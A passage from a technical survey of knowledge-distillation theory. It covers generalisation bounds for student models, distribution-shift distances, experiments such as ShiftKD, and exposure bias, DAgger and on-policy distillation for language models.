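Dao and colleagues tested both methods with ten folds and averaged the results over five runs. Five of their datasets were tables of numbers and categories: FICO, StumbleUpon, Adult, Higgs and MAGIC. Both the teachers and the students were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

They produced an overfitted teacher with a forest of 500 trees and distilled it into students of 1 to 40 trees. On FICO, cross-fitting raised the student's AUC by up to 4 percentage points. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) They produced an underfitted teacher by limiting the depth of its 100 trees and distilled it into students of 10 trees. Loss correction improved the students on all five datasets, most when the teacher's trees were shallow. On Adult, students of the shallowest teachers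 became more accurate than their teachers because the correction gave the students access to the true labels.

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, with an 8-layer residual network as the student and teachers of 14 to 56 layers. They omitted random flipping and cropping of training images so that the teachers would overfit. Cross-fitting and loss correction together raised student accuracy by up to 1.5%. Cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers, and its effect was clearer in test cross-entropy than in accuracy. Loss correction added a small further gain, but when $\alpha$ was too large, training became unstable and accuracy fell sharply.

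Each method helped with the failure it was meant to fix, which fits the theory well. But engineers normally train image classifiers with flipping and cropping on, so the CIFAR-10 gain may be larger than they would see in practice.

### Stable teachers

Dao and colleagues allow for every teacher that training might have produced. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, instead assume that replacing any one of the $n$ labelled examples changes the teacher's output by at most $\beta$ on every input. The student can be any function in $F$ within a chosen distance of the teacher on every input, so the set of allowed students depends on the data.

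When one example changes, this set moves with the teacher. Each student in the old set has a counterpart in the new one, obtained by adding the change in the teacher's output. (This requires the counterpart to be in $F$ as well, which is a strong assumption if the student is much simpler than the teacher.) If the loss changes no faster than the output, the two students' losses differ by at most $\beta$. The largest gap between true and measured risk therefore changes by at most $1/n+2\beta$, where the fixed-teacher proof had $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

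$$R(f)\le\widehat R(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}^{\diamond}_n+(1+2\beta n)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every allowed student. Both risks use the true labels. The complexity $\mathrm{Rad}^{\diamond}_n$ counts only students close to a teacher trained on some mixture of two samples.

If $\beta=1/n$, the last term is three times its fixed-teacher value, or about 0.046 for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$. Methods that minimise a strongly convex function of the weights typically have a $\beta$ of this order. The memorising teacher has a $\beta$ near 1, because changing one label changes its output on that input from almost 0 to 1, and this makes the bound useless. Similarly, the critical radius in Dao and colleagues' theorem stays constant for this teacher.

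Foster and colleagues require only the teacher to be stable, whereas older stability bounds require the final model to be stable. The student's training can therefore jump between very different functions near the teacher. But their bound has the slow $1/\sqrt n$ rate, and they left a localised version for later work.

*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (Li and He, 2026) also starts from a stable teacher that labels its own training inputs. It bounds the student's expected gap by the teacher's expected gap plus $\sigma\sqrt{2K_n}$, where $\sigma = \tfrac{\sqrt n}{2}(2\beta+\tfrac1n)$ for losses between 0 and 1. Here $K_n$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of the student and the teacher-labelled data and the joint distribution of the teacher and the original data.

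With $\beta=1/n$ and 10,000 examples, $\sigma$ is 0.015, so a divergence $K_n$ of 10 adds 0.067 to the bound. But $K_n$ can grow with the sample size. In a linear example with Gaussian noise, Li and He find that their bound on $K_n$ grows in proportion to $n$ when the student is too simple to reproduce the teacher. If $K_n$ is $n/10$, the extra term is 0.67 regardless of the number of examples. The bound is therefore weakest for a small student with a much larger teacher, which is the case most engineers care about.

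## When training inputs differ from deployment inputs

The teacher is again fixed. The bounds on the generalisation gap apply to new inputs from $Q$, the distribution that supplied the transfer set. If the student $f$ is used on inputs from another distribution $P$, its mismatch with the teacher may be higher there, so the bound on its task risk must also allow for the difference $M_P(f)-M_Q(f)$. Bounds usually replace this difference with a distance between $P$ and $Q$ that doesn't depend on the particular student. There are several such distances, and a shift that makes one useless may hardly affect another.

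### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert.$$

Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the two distributions, and let $A$ be the set of inputs where $p$ is larger than $q$. The mismatch $\ell_f(x)=d(f(x),t(x))$ lies between 0 and 1, so

$$M_P(f)-M_Q(f)=\int\ell_f\,(p-q)\,dx\le\int_A(p-q)\,dx=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

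The inequality leaves out the inputs where $p$ is smaller than $q$, because those inputs can only lower the integral, and replaces the mismatch by 1 everywhere else. Mansour and colleagues state the bound with the $L^1$ distance $\int\lvert p-q\rvert\,dx$, which is twice as large.

This bound holds for any student and teacher, but it assumes the worst case, in which they disagree completely wherever $P$ has the higher density. It was loose for Hinton and colleagues' transfer set, which contained no threes. About 10.1% of the test images were threes, so the total variation distance was about 0.101. The error counts imply that the student and teacher disagreed on at most 200 of the 1,010 threes, so the mismatch rose by at most 0.02.

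Total variation is also close to useless when many features change slightly at once. The distance is 0.04 if a single Gaussian feature shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, but 0.89 if 1,000 independent features all shift by that much.

### Density ratios

The second bound multiplies the mismatch on $Q$ instead of adding to it. Let $C$ be the largest value of $p(x)/q(x)$. Then

$$M_P(f)=\int\ell_f\,\frac pq\,q\,dx\le C\,M_Q(f).$$

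Suppose night scenes make up 1% of the transfer images and 10% of the deployment images, and nothing else differs. Then $C=10$ and the total variation distance is 0.09. If the mismatch on $Q$ is 0.001, the density-ratio bound on $M_P(f)$ is 0.01, while the total variation bound is 0.091. But if the mismatch on $Q$ is 0.1, the density-ratio bound is 1, which any mismatch rate satisfies, and the total variation bound is 0.19.

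The ratio also multiplies the generalisation gap. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, the limit on the gap rises from 0.115 to 1.15 when $C=10$. The density ratio is therefore most useful with a fast rate, such as when a yes-or-no student matches the teacher on the whole transfer set. Hsu and colleagues' 2021 bound for trained networks contains a similar ratio.

If $P$ contains inputs that $Q$ never produces, such as the threes, $C$ is infinite. It can be infinite even when the distributions overlap everywhere. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) gives the example of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means $\mu_1$ for training and $\mu_2$ for use. Their ratio is $\exp((\mu_2-\mu_1)x-(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)/2)$, which grows without limit however close the means are. An average of the squared ratio works better here. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

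$$M_P(f)\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(p/q)^2\big]\,M_Q(f)}.$$

For a shift of 0.1 the average is about 1.01, so a mismatch of 0.001 on $Q$ guarantees at most 0.032 on $P$.

Multiplying each training loss by $p(x)/q(x)$ corrects for the shift, because the expected weighted loss equals $M_P(f)$. Zaheer and colleagues derive a bound for this method but note that the densities are generally unavailable. The weights also make the loss more variable. For a given student, the variance is lowest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,\ell_f(x)$, which means sampling most heavily where student and teacher disagree.

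### Wasserstein distance

Neither bound depends on how far apart the inputs are. If a faulty sensor moves every input by a tiny amount, $P$ and $Q$ may not overlap at all, but a student whose outputs change smoothly will barely be affected.

To define the Wasserstein distance $W(P,Q)$, pair random inputs $X$ from $P$ with random inputs $X'$ from $Q$, and choose the pairing that makes the average distance between them as small as possible. That average is $W(P,Q)$. If the mismatch is Lipschitz with constant $L$, then

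$$M_P(f)-M_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_f(X)-\ell_f(X')\big]\le L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert=L\,W(P,Q).$$

For the truncated absolute loss, $L$ is at most the student's Lipschitz constant plus the teacher's. A linear student with norm at most 5 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 5. If the teacher's constant is also at most 5 and the sensor shifts every input by 0.002, the mismatch rises by at most 0.02.

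This bound therefore depends on the teacher's behaviour, unlike the bound on the generalisation gap. A teacher that outputs hard labels jumps from one class to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. A neural network may have a finite $L$ that is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound also gives no useful guarantee when the deployment inputs are far from all the training inputs.

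### Differences that the students can detect

Many differences between $P$ and $Q$ make no difference to a simple student. If no student in $F$ uses colour, for example, a change in colour alone cannot change any student's output. The discrepancy distance, which Mansour and colleagues introduced in 2009, includes only differences that affect how often two students disagree:

$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)=\sup_{f,g\in F}\big\lvert\mathbb{E}_P\,d(f(x),g(x))-\mathbb{E}_Q\,d(f(x),g(x))\big\rvert.$$

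If the teacher belongs to $F$, we can take $g=t$, so $M_P(f)-M_Q(f)$ is at most the discrepancy.

Suppose $Q$ is uniform over the odd numbers from 1 to 199, and $P$ is uniform over the even numbers from 2 to 200. The total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio is infinite. But if every student answers "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it, two students disagree only on the numbers between their thresholds. The counts of odd and even numbers in that range differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is 0.01.

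With losses between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is never larger than the total variation distance. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the corresponding result for the $L^1$ distance. The discrepancy is also easier to estimate, since Mansour and colleagues prove that an unlabelled sample from each distribution is enough, with an error that depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class. Total variation can't be estimated this way, because two samples from continuous distributions share no points, so the distance between the samples is 1 even if $P=Q$.

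A small student usually can't reproduce its teacher exactly, so $t$ is often outside $F$. Applying the triangle inequality through any student $g$ in $F$ then gives

$$M_P(f)\le M_Q(f)+\mathrm{disc}(P,Q)+\min_{g\in F}\big[M_P(g)+M_Q(g)\big].$$

The last term is large if no student can match the teacher on both distributions. If the class is so rich that, for any set of inputs, some two students disagree on exactly that set, the discrepancy equals the total variation distance.

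Mansour and colleagues also show how to reduce the discrepancy by reweighting the training inputs. For threshold students, each input's weight is the share of deployment inputs that fall between it and the next training input. Reweighting cannot correct for a region with no training inputs. If two students differ throughout that region and nowhere else, and it contains 10% of the deployment inputs, the discrepancy stays at 0.1 or more.

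Distillation offers a more direct solution when unlabelled inputs from $P$ are available, because the teacher can label them. Comparing the finished student with the teacher on fresh inputs from $P$ bounds their mismatch on $P$ without using a distance between $P$ and $Q$. The engineer can also add inputs from $P$ to the transfer set, which brings $Q$ closer to $P$.

### Completing the linear example

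We can now put all four terms together for the linear student with norm at most 5. Suppose its measured mismatch is 0.03, the total variation distance is 0.05 and the teacher's task risk on $P$ is 0.08. If the measured mismatch stays at 0.03 as the transfer set grows, the bounds at 99% probability are:

| Teacher-labelled inputs | Generalisation gap | Task risk on $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.115 | 0.275 |
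| 100,000 | 0.036 | 0.196 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.172 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.16 |

Labelling more inputs cannot bring the bound below 0.16, the sum of the other three terms. With a million or more labelled inputs, halving the total variation distance would lower the bound by 0.025, more than twice as much as unlimited further labelling would.

The engineer may know the teacher's error only on $Q$. If each input has the same label probabilities under both distributions, the total is the same with $R_Q(t)$ in place of $R_P(t)$. To see this, apply the total variation bound to the student's own task loss, which gives

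$$R_P(f)\le R_Q(f)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le M_Q(f)+R_Q(t)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the relation between inputs and labels also changes, this argument fails, and the teacher's error on $P$ can be far higher than its error on $Q$.

### Lost agreement and teacher mistakes

A student can fail on $P$ because it stops matching the teacher or because the teacher is wrong there. More teacher-labelled inputs from $P$ can correct only the first problem.

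*Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which students disagreed with their teacher mostly on groups missing from the training data. In one, the models classified celebrity faces as male or female. The 500 training images contained only young blond women and older men who weren't blond, while the test images covered all eight combinations of sex, age and hair colour. Student and teacher disagreed on 2,351 test images, 96% of which belonged to the missing groups. A high share is partly to be expected, because six of the eight groups were missing. But in a similar test with birds and backgrounds, only two of the four groups were missing, and they accounted for 94% of the disagreements.

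The teacher itself fails in one of the tests reported in *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The test uses ColorMNIST, a two-class digit task in which colour usually predicts the correct label during training but the opposite label at test time. The teacher's test accuracy was 11.93%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it had learned to rely on colour. The distilled student scored 12.86%. These accuracies sum to 24.8%, so both models were wrong on at least three quarters of the test images. Because there are only two classes, they gave the same answer on all of those images.

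The two problems can also offset each other. For squared loss, Hara and Hino express the difference between the student's true error and its mismatch as the teacher's error plus a correction for correlation. Written out in full, with $y$ as the true value, the identity is

$$\mathbb{E}(y-f)^2=\mathbb{E}(y-t)^2+\mathbb{E}(t-f)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-t)(t-f)\big].$$

The last term is negative if the student tends to depart from the teacher in the direction of the truth.

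### How distilled students perform under shift

ColorMNIST is one of five image datasets in the ShiftKD benchmark, which covers more than 30 methods, including 16 ways of distilling and 11 ways of augmenting or pruning the training data. In the main tests, the teacher was a 50-layer residual network and the student an 18-layer one. The students trained on true labels as well as the teacher's outputs, and model selection did not use the test distribution.

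Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test inputs have features that never occur in training, as when a model trained on photographs and paintings is tested on cartoons. Zhang and colleagues measure this shift as the part of the total variation distance that comes from features found in only one of the two distributions, where the density ratio is zero or undefined. In a correlation shift, the features occur in both distributions, but their relation to the label changes. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet mainly have diversity shift, while CelebA-Blond and ColorMNIST have correlation shift.

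| Test accuracy (%) | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | CelebA-Blond | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.59 | 70.74 | 38.80 | 84.74 | 11.93 |
| Student without distillation | 75.99 | 63.47 | 34.42 | 83.91 | 11.01 |
| Student with plain distillation | 81.12 | 65.44 | 37.50 | 84.55 | 12.86 |

Plain distillation helped on every dataset, and none of the 15 more elaborate distillation methods beat its average accuracy, although two matched it. It closed most of the gap between student and teacher on PACS, but only about a quarter of the gap on OfficeHome. The best augmentation methods raised average accuracy from 56.3% to 57.3%, while adding Gaussian noise to the images lowered it to 45.0%.

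A better teacher made little difference to the student. On PACS, a larger teacher was slightly more accurate (83.3%), but its student reached only 78.8%. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained a ColorMNIST teacher with a method meant to discourage reliance on shortcuts such as colour. The teacher's accuracy rose from 23.77% to 26.58%, and the student's from 10.28% to 11.38%.

The way the student was trained mattered much more. Its accuracy on PACS fell from 81.1% to 38.2% without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and to 61.6% when Adam replaced stochastic gradient descent as the optimiser. The distance bounds cannot explain these differences, because the bounds allow for the worst student in $F$, regardless of which student training is likely to find.

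Language models can lose even more accuracy when inputs shift. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, report that the gap between teacher and student widens on shifted data. They distilled a student of about 71 million parameters on SQuAD-v2, a set of questions about short passages. The student's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer out of 100, was 70.6 on SQuAD-v2 but 28.2 on another question set, Natural Questions. A similar student lost only 1.3 percentage points on sentiment classification when tested on a new set of reviews.

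To reduce the loss, Kannangara and Dutta had another language model paraphrase each training example five times, then gave less weight to examples on which the teacher's answer varied with the wording. The score on Natural Questions rose to 52.1, but the score on SQuAD-v2 fell to 51.4. The paraphrases explain almost all of both changes, because the same paraphrases without the weights gave 51.9 and 51.5. A theorem in the paper supports the weighting, but it assumes that the teacher's responses to irrelevant features average out to zero, so it doesn't cover a teacher with a systematic bias, such as the ColorMNIST teacher.

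More training data also helped under shift. Kannangara and Dutta tested the weighted method on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When they increased the number of examples from 5,000 to 50,000, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.4% on the original task and from 52.0% to 68.2% on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words. Extra draws from $Q$ can therefore considerably reduce the drop in accuracy from $Q$ to $P$ in practice, although there is no guarantee that they will.

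### Training on generated inputs

An engineer with few real inputs can use a generative model to make more. The transfer set then comes from the generator's distribution, so $Q$ differs from $P$ unless the generator is perfect. Zaheer and colleagues (2022) proved two theorems about what the student gains from the generated inputs despite this mismatch.

Both rely on the compression described earlier, in which an encoder turns the $D$ coordinates of each input into $d$ numbers and a decoder turns these back into an input. The student, teacher, decoder and distillation loss must all be Lipschitz, and the loss must be bounded.

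Theorem 3.1 applies to real inputs, which the decoder must be able to reconstruct to within a distance $\epsilon$. The proof replaces each real input with its reconstruction, which changes the mismatch by at most $L\epsilon$. On reconstructions, the mismatch is a Lipschitz function of only $d$ numbers, so the complexity falls as $n^{-1/d}$ instead of $n^{-1/D}$. With $\widetilde R(f)$ again denoting the distilled risk, with probability at least $1-\delta$

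$$R(f)\le\widetilde R(f)+O\big(n^{-1/d}\big)+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\Big)+L\epsilon+O\big(\sqrt K\;\mathbb{E}\lVert t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert_2\big).$$

Theorem 3.2 applies to independent inputs that come straight from the decoder. These inputs need no reconstruction, so the bound has no $L\epsilon$ term, but it gains a Wasserstein term for the distance between real and generated inputs. Zaheer and colleagues write this term as $W(P,Q)$, but it should be $L\,W(P,Q)$ because they drop the Lipschitz constant in the last step of their proof.

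If the generated inputs are exact reconstructions of real ones, pairing each with its original shows that $W(P,Q)\le\epsilon$, so nothing is lost by using them. But they add little new information, so the method adds random noise to the $d$ numbers before decoding. More noise gives more varied inputs but can also move $Q$ further from $P$. Generating more inputs reduces the complexity term but leaves the Wasserstein term unchanged.

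Zaheer and colleagues tested the method by training a small image classifier on different fractions of ImageNet. The method matched ordinary training on hard labels with four times as many images, and it took a quarter as many training steps. But the teacher had trained on all of ImageNet, and the generator had trained on the same images without labels, so both could pass on information from images that the student's training set lacked. Theorem 3.2 also does not apply to the experiment, because many generated images came from the same few originals and so were not independent.

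Their tests on datasets with many rare classes fit the Wasserstein term better. The test sets contained all classes equally often, so class frequencies differed between training and testing. On the ImageNet version, adding generated images raised the student's accuracy to 53.2%, from 47.2% with plain distillation. On two scene datasets, which matched the generator's training images less well, the gains were only 2.1 and 1.7 points.

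In *Generative Modeling Helps Weak Supervision (and Vice Versa)*, Boecking, Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a bound with a similar structure for generated images labelled by a vote among several rough rules. It adds a Rademacher term, a sampling term, a penalty for the generator's total variation error and a penalty for wrong labels. The generator's penalty depends on how many real images the generator learned from, so producing more synthetic images cannot reduce that penalty.

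Generated inputs can also target cases where the student no longer matches the teacher. Popp and colleagues start from a real image and search for a version that the teacher classifies confidently but the student gets wrong. Adding these images gave higher accuracy on the worst-performing group in three datasets than earlier methods of generating images did. This approach relies on the teacher being right about the new images. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) points out that earlier studies of distillation under distribution shift examined the student's data but neglected whether the teacher's inputs lie outside its training distribution.

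Real images can be the wrong training inputs when the teacher is an image generator. Such a teacher turns noise into an image in many small steps, and the student learns to do it in a few. *Flow Map Distillation Without Data* (2025) explains that engineers usually train the student on real images with added noise, which can differ from the half-finished images the teacher produces. Even a student that has converged perfectly on the noisy images may fail to reproduce the teacher. Fine-tuning the teacher before training the student can widen the difference between the two sets of images.

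A student language model can write its own training text, which brings $Q$ closer to the inputs the student will see in deployment. But *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) notes that this only determines where the teacher gives guidance and does not improve that guidance.

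## Language models: errors that change the student's later inputs

When the student writes text, $P$ depends on which student the engineer trains, which has not been the case so far. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its input at each step, called the prefix, is the prompt plus everything it has already written. If the student trains on the teacher's texts, $Q$ consists of teacher-written prefixes, but in use the student must continue prefixes it wrote itself. If it gets a digit wrong in the second line of a calculation, that digit is part of its input for the third line, and the teacher's texts may contain nothing similar.

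$P$ therefore depends on the student $f$. The training prefixes aren't independent draws either, because each prefix in a text contains the one before it.

The resulting loss of accuracy is usually called exposure bias. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the student's average mismatch on its own prefixes minus its average mismatch on the teacher's prefixes, which is $M_P(f)-M_Q(f)$ in the notation used here.

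### From token errors to whole texts

Let $t(\cdot\mid s)$ and $f(\cdot\mid s)$ be the teacher's and student's distributions for the next token after prefix $s$, and suppose every text has $L$ tokens. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions for token $k$, averaged over teacher-written prefixes. Assume the average of $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_L$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

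To compare whole texts, imagine that the teacher writes the first $k$ tokens and the student writes the rest, and let $H_k$ be the distribution of the result. Then $H_L$ is the distribution $P_t$ of the teacher's texts, and $H_0$ is the distribution $P_f$ of the student's. $H_k$ and $H_{k-1}$ differ only in who writes token $k$. In both, the teacher wrote everything before that token and the student writes everything after it, so the distance between them is exactly $\varepsilon_k$. By the triangle inequality,

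$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t,P_f)\le\sum_{k=1}^L\mathrm{TV}(H_k,H_{k-1})=\sum_{k=1}^L\varepsilon_k\le L\varepsilon.$$

This bound does not depend on how the student behaves after its first mistake. Once the student's text differs from the teacher's, the two count as different, and further mistakes cannot increase the distance.

Further mistakes do matter if the cost is a sum over tokens. Suppose each token costs between 0 and 1. Replacing the teacher with the student at token $k$ can change the cost of that token and of every later one, which is $L-k+1$ tokens in all. The student's expected total cost therefore exceeds the teacher's by at most

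$$\sum_{k=1}^L(L-k+1)\,\varepsilon_k\le L^2\varepsilon.$$

If the error is the same at every position, the sum is $\varepsilon L(L+1)/2$. A student comes close to this sum if it has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong at each token and never recovers.

For texts of 1,000 tokens and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the distance between whole texts is at most 0.1, so the student's success rate on any test that marks a whole text right or wrong is within 10 percentage points of the teacher's. The student that never recovers goes wrong in 9.5% of its texts and produces about 48 bad tokens per text on average, close to the limit of 50 for equal errors. Its mismatch on its own prefixes is about 0.048, almost 500 times its mismatch on the teacher's prefixes. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the student departs from the teacher on only one token in a thousand, but the bound on the distance is 1, which gives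 no guarantee.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the quadratic rate for the wrong quantity. It assumes an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step on teacher-written prefixes, and concludes that the distance between whole sequences grows as $L^2\varepsilon$ in the worst case, where $L$ is the number of reasoning steps. The proof bounds this distance by a sum of errors on student-written prefixes. That sum can grow quadratically, but it can be much larger than the distance. A later theorem uses $L^2\varepsilon$ as a lower bound on the distance, which can't be right in general because total variation distance never exceeds 1 and $L^2\varepsilon$ is 100 in the example above.

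Other papers from 2026 have the linear rate. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, sum errors on teacher-written histories, as in the derivation above. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, bound the divergence along a teacher's continuation by a term proportional to the continuation's length.

### The same bound in KL divergence

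Training usually minimises cross-entropy, so it helps to have a bound in terms of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities over the teacher's texts gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_f)=\sum_{k=1}^L\mathbb{E}_{s\sim t}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,f(\cdot\mid s)\big)=L\kappa,$$

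where $\kappa$ is the average divergence per token. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t,P_f)\le\sqrt{L\kappa/2}.$$

With 1,000 tokens and $\kappa=0.00002$, the bound is again 0.1. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each token and summing the results would give 3.2, which is useless. For a fixed $\kappa$, the bound grows with the square root of the length. The disadvantage is that halving the bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

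The student's expected cross-entropy on the teacher's text equals $L\kappa$ plus the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student. Ordinary next-token training on teacher-written text therefore minimises an empirical version of the quantity in this bound.

### One text is one sample

The bounds for a fixed teacher still apply if we treat each text as one input and the average mismatch over its tokens as the loss. The sample size $n$ is then the number of independent texts. The complexity of the student class and $n$ determine how small an $\varepsilon$ we can guarantee.

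This can require a very large number of texts. To guarantee that whole texts of 1,000 tokens differ by at most 0.1, we need $\varepsilon\le0.0001$. For a class of five million students and a failure probability of 0.01, the $1/\sqrt n$ bound for finite classes then requires about a billion texts, even if the measured mismatch is zero.

A better method is to count mistakes by the text. Suppose the teacher and all the students are deterministic, the class $F$ contains the teacher, and training finds a student that reproduces all $n$ teacher texts. If a student disagrees with the teacher somewhere in a new text with probability $p$, it matches all $n$ training texts with probability $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every student that matches them all satisfies

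$$p\le\frac{\ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Such a student writes the same text as the teacher until their first disagreement, so $p$ is also the probability that its own text differs from the teacher's. Since $L$ doesn't appear in the bound, about 200 texts are enough. If we used this bound only for the token error $\varepsilon$ and then multiplied by $L$, we would need 200,000 texts.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a similar result for models that output probabilities. Behaviour cloning is the name in robotics and control for training on recorded actions of an expert, and next-token training on teacher-written text is an example of it. They assume that the class contains the teacher and that training minimises the log loss over $n$ independent texts. Their bound on the Hellinger distance (another measure of the difference between distributions) implies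 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t,P_f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In the example, about 4,000 texts guarantee a distance of at most 0.1. A teacher that samples its tokens is therefore harder to copy than a deterministic one. Foster, Block and Misra prove that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate is unavoidable in general.

The bound can still depend on the length $L$ through the size of the function class, $|F|$. If the student has separate weights for each position, $\ln|F|$ grows in proportion to $L$. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, uses the same weights at every position, but longer tasks may require a more complex function. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster, Block and Misra found that the student's shortfall didn't increase with the number of steps. When the task was to close a sequence of brackets in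 the right order, both the shortfall and the teacher's complexity, estimated from its weights, increased with length.

The result also assumes that the student's class contains the teacher, which is often false for a small student. If the best available student still disagrees with the teacher on a fraction of tokens, the factor of $L$ can return, and training on more texts won't remove it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concludes that, in the worst case, an efficient training method is unlikely to reduce this dependence on length substantially.

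Longer texts don't increase $n$, but they can contain useful information. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports experiments with fixed prefixes in which performance improved with the number of supervised tokens, but by progressively smaller amounts.

### DAgger

If the difficulty is that the student meets prefixes missing from its training data, an obvious remedy is to collect those prefixes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed this in 2011 in an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It repeats three steps:

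1. Let the current student write texts.
2. Ask the teacher what it would write next after each prefix in them.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain the student.

To see what this gains, reverse the order of writing in the earlier proof, so that the student writes the first $k$ tokens and the teacher writes the rest. Let $\mu$ be the largest difference that the choice of one token can make to the expected total cost when the teacher writes everything after it. Changing the writer of token $k$ then changes the expected cost by at most $\mu$ times the mismatch at that token. If the average mismatch on student-written prefixes is at most $\varepsilon'$, the student's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most

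$$\mu L\varepsilon'.$$

With $L=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon'=0.0001$ and $\mu=5$, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 50 when a student trained on the teacher's prefixes makes equal errors at each position. But the two errors are averages over different prefixes, and $\varepsilon'$ may be harder to reduce.

DAgger therefore needs mistakes to be recoverable, so that $\mu$ is small. A false premise in a proof may ruin everything after it, in which case $\mu$ can be as large as $L$ and the quadratic rate returns. Some student in the class must also do well on the prefixes that students produce, and the teacher must be available to label them during training. Each round depends on the student trained so far, so the rounds aren't independent samples from one distribution. The analysis therefore uses online learning theory, which bounds total error over a sequence of changing problems.

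Interaction doesn't always help, even when mistakes are recoverable. Foster, Block and Misra prove that if the class contains the teacher and uses the same weights at every step, no interactive method improves on their bound for every class. Their lower bound for deterministic teachers holds even when $\mu=1$. They also construct a two-step task where interaction helps very much, because the teacher's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct on the second step. An interactive student needs only a few attempts, while one trained on recorded actions must learn the difficult first action.

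### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student generates a text, the teacher computes next-token probabilities for its prefixes, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Training on teacher-generated text is called off-policy. On-policy training often uses the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,t)$, which penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,f)$, penalises it for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher.

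The chain rule works in this direction too. The reverse divergences, added up over student-written prefixes, equal $\mathrm{KL}(P_f\,\|\,P_t)$. Xie and colleagues combine the two versions of Pinsker's inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t,P_f)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\min\big\{\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_f),\,\mathrm{KL}(P_f\,\|\,P_t)\big\}}.$$

A small total loss on either set of prefixes is therefore enough to keep the student's texts close to the teacher's. Both losses can fall to zero if the student can match the teacher exactly, but otherwise different students may minimise the two losses.

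*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a student has several teachers, the best student under forward KL averages their probabilities, while the best student under reverse KL takes their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. With two possible answers, if one teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.5, the student gives it about 0.75 under forward KL and 0.91 under reverse KL. But if the teachers give it 0.9 and 0.001, the student gives it 0.45 under forward KL and 0.09 under reverse KL, so a single badly mistaken teacher does much more harm under reverse KL.

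On-policy distillation also assumes that the teacher's advice is good on prefixes the teacher would not have written, but this assumption often fails. *ADWIN* (2026) reports that the teacher's next-token distribution becomes broader at later positions in student-written text, where the prefixes are increasingly unlike the teacher's own. Zhou and colleagues let the teacher take over partway through a student's text and found that the teacher's uncertainty fell as it wrote. They saw no comparable fall when the student kept writing.

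In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that these unreliable targets can make training unstable. They distilled a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model into a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Standard on-policy distillation raised the student's average score on three mathematics tests from 41.3 to 46.8. The score reached 49.9 with a method that used reverse KL mainly on tokens the teacher was likely to accept, forward KL on the others, and some teacher-written prefixes.

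### When the teacher makes random mistakes

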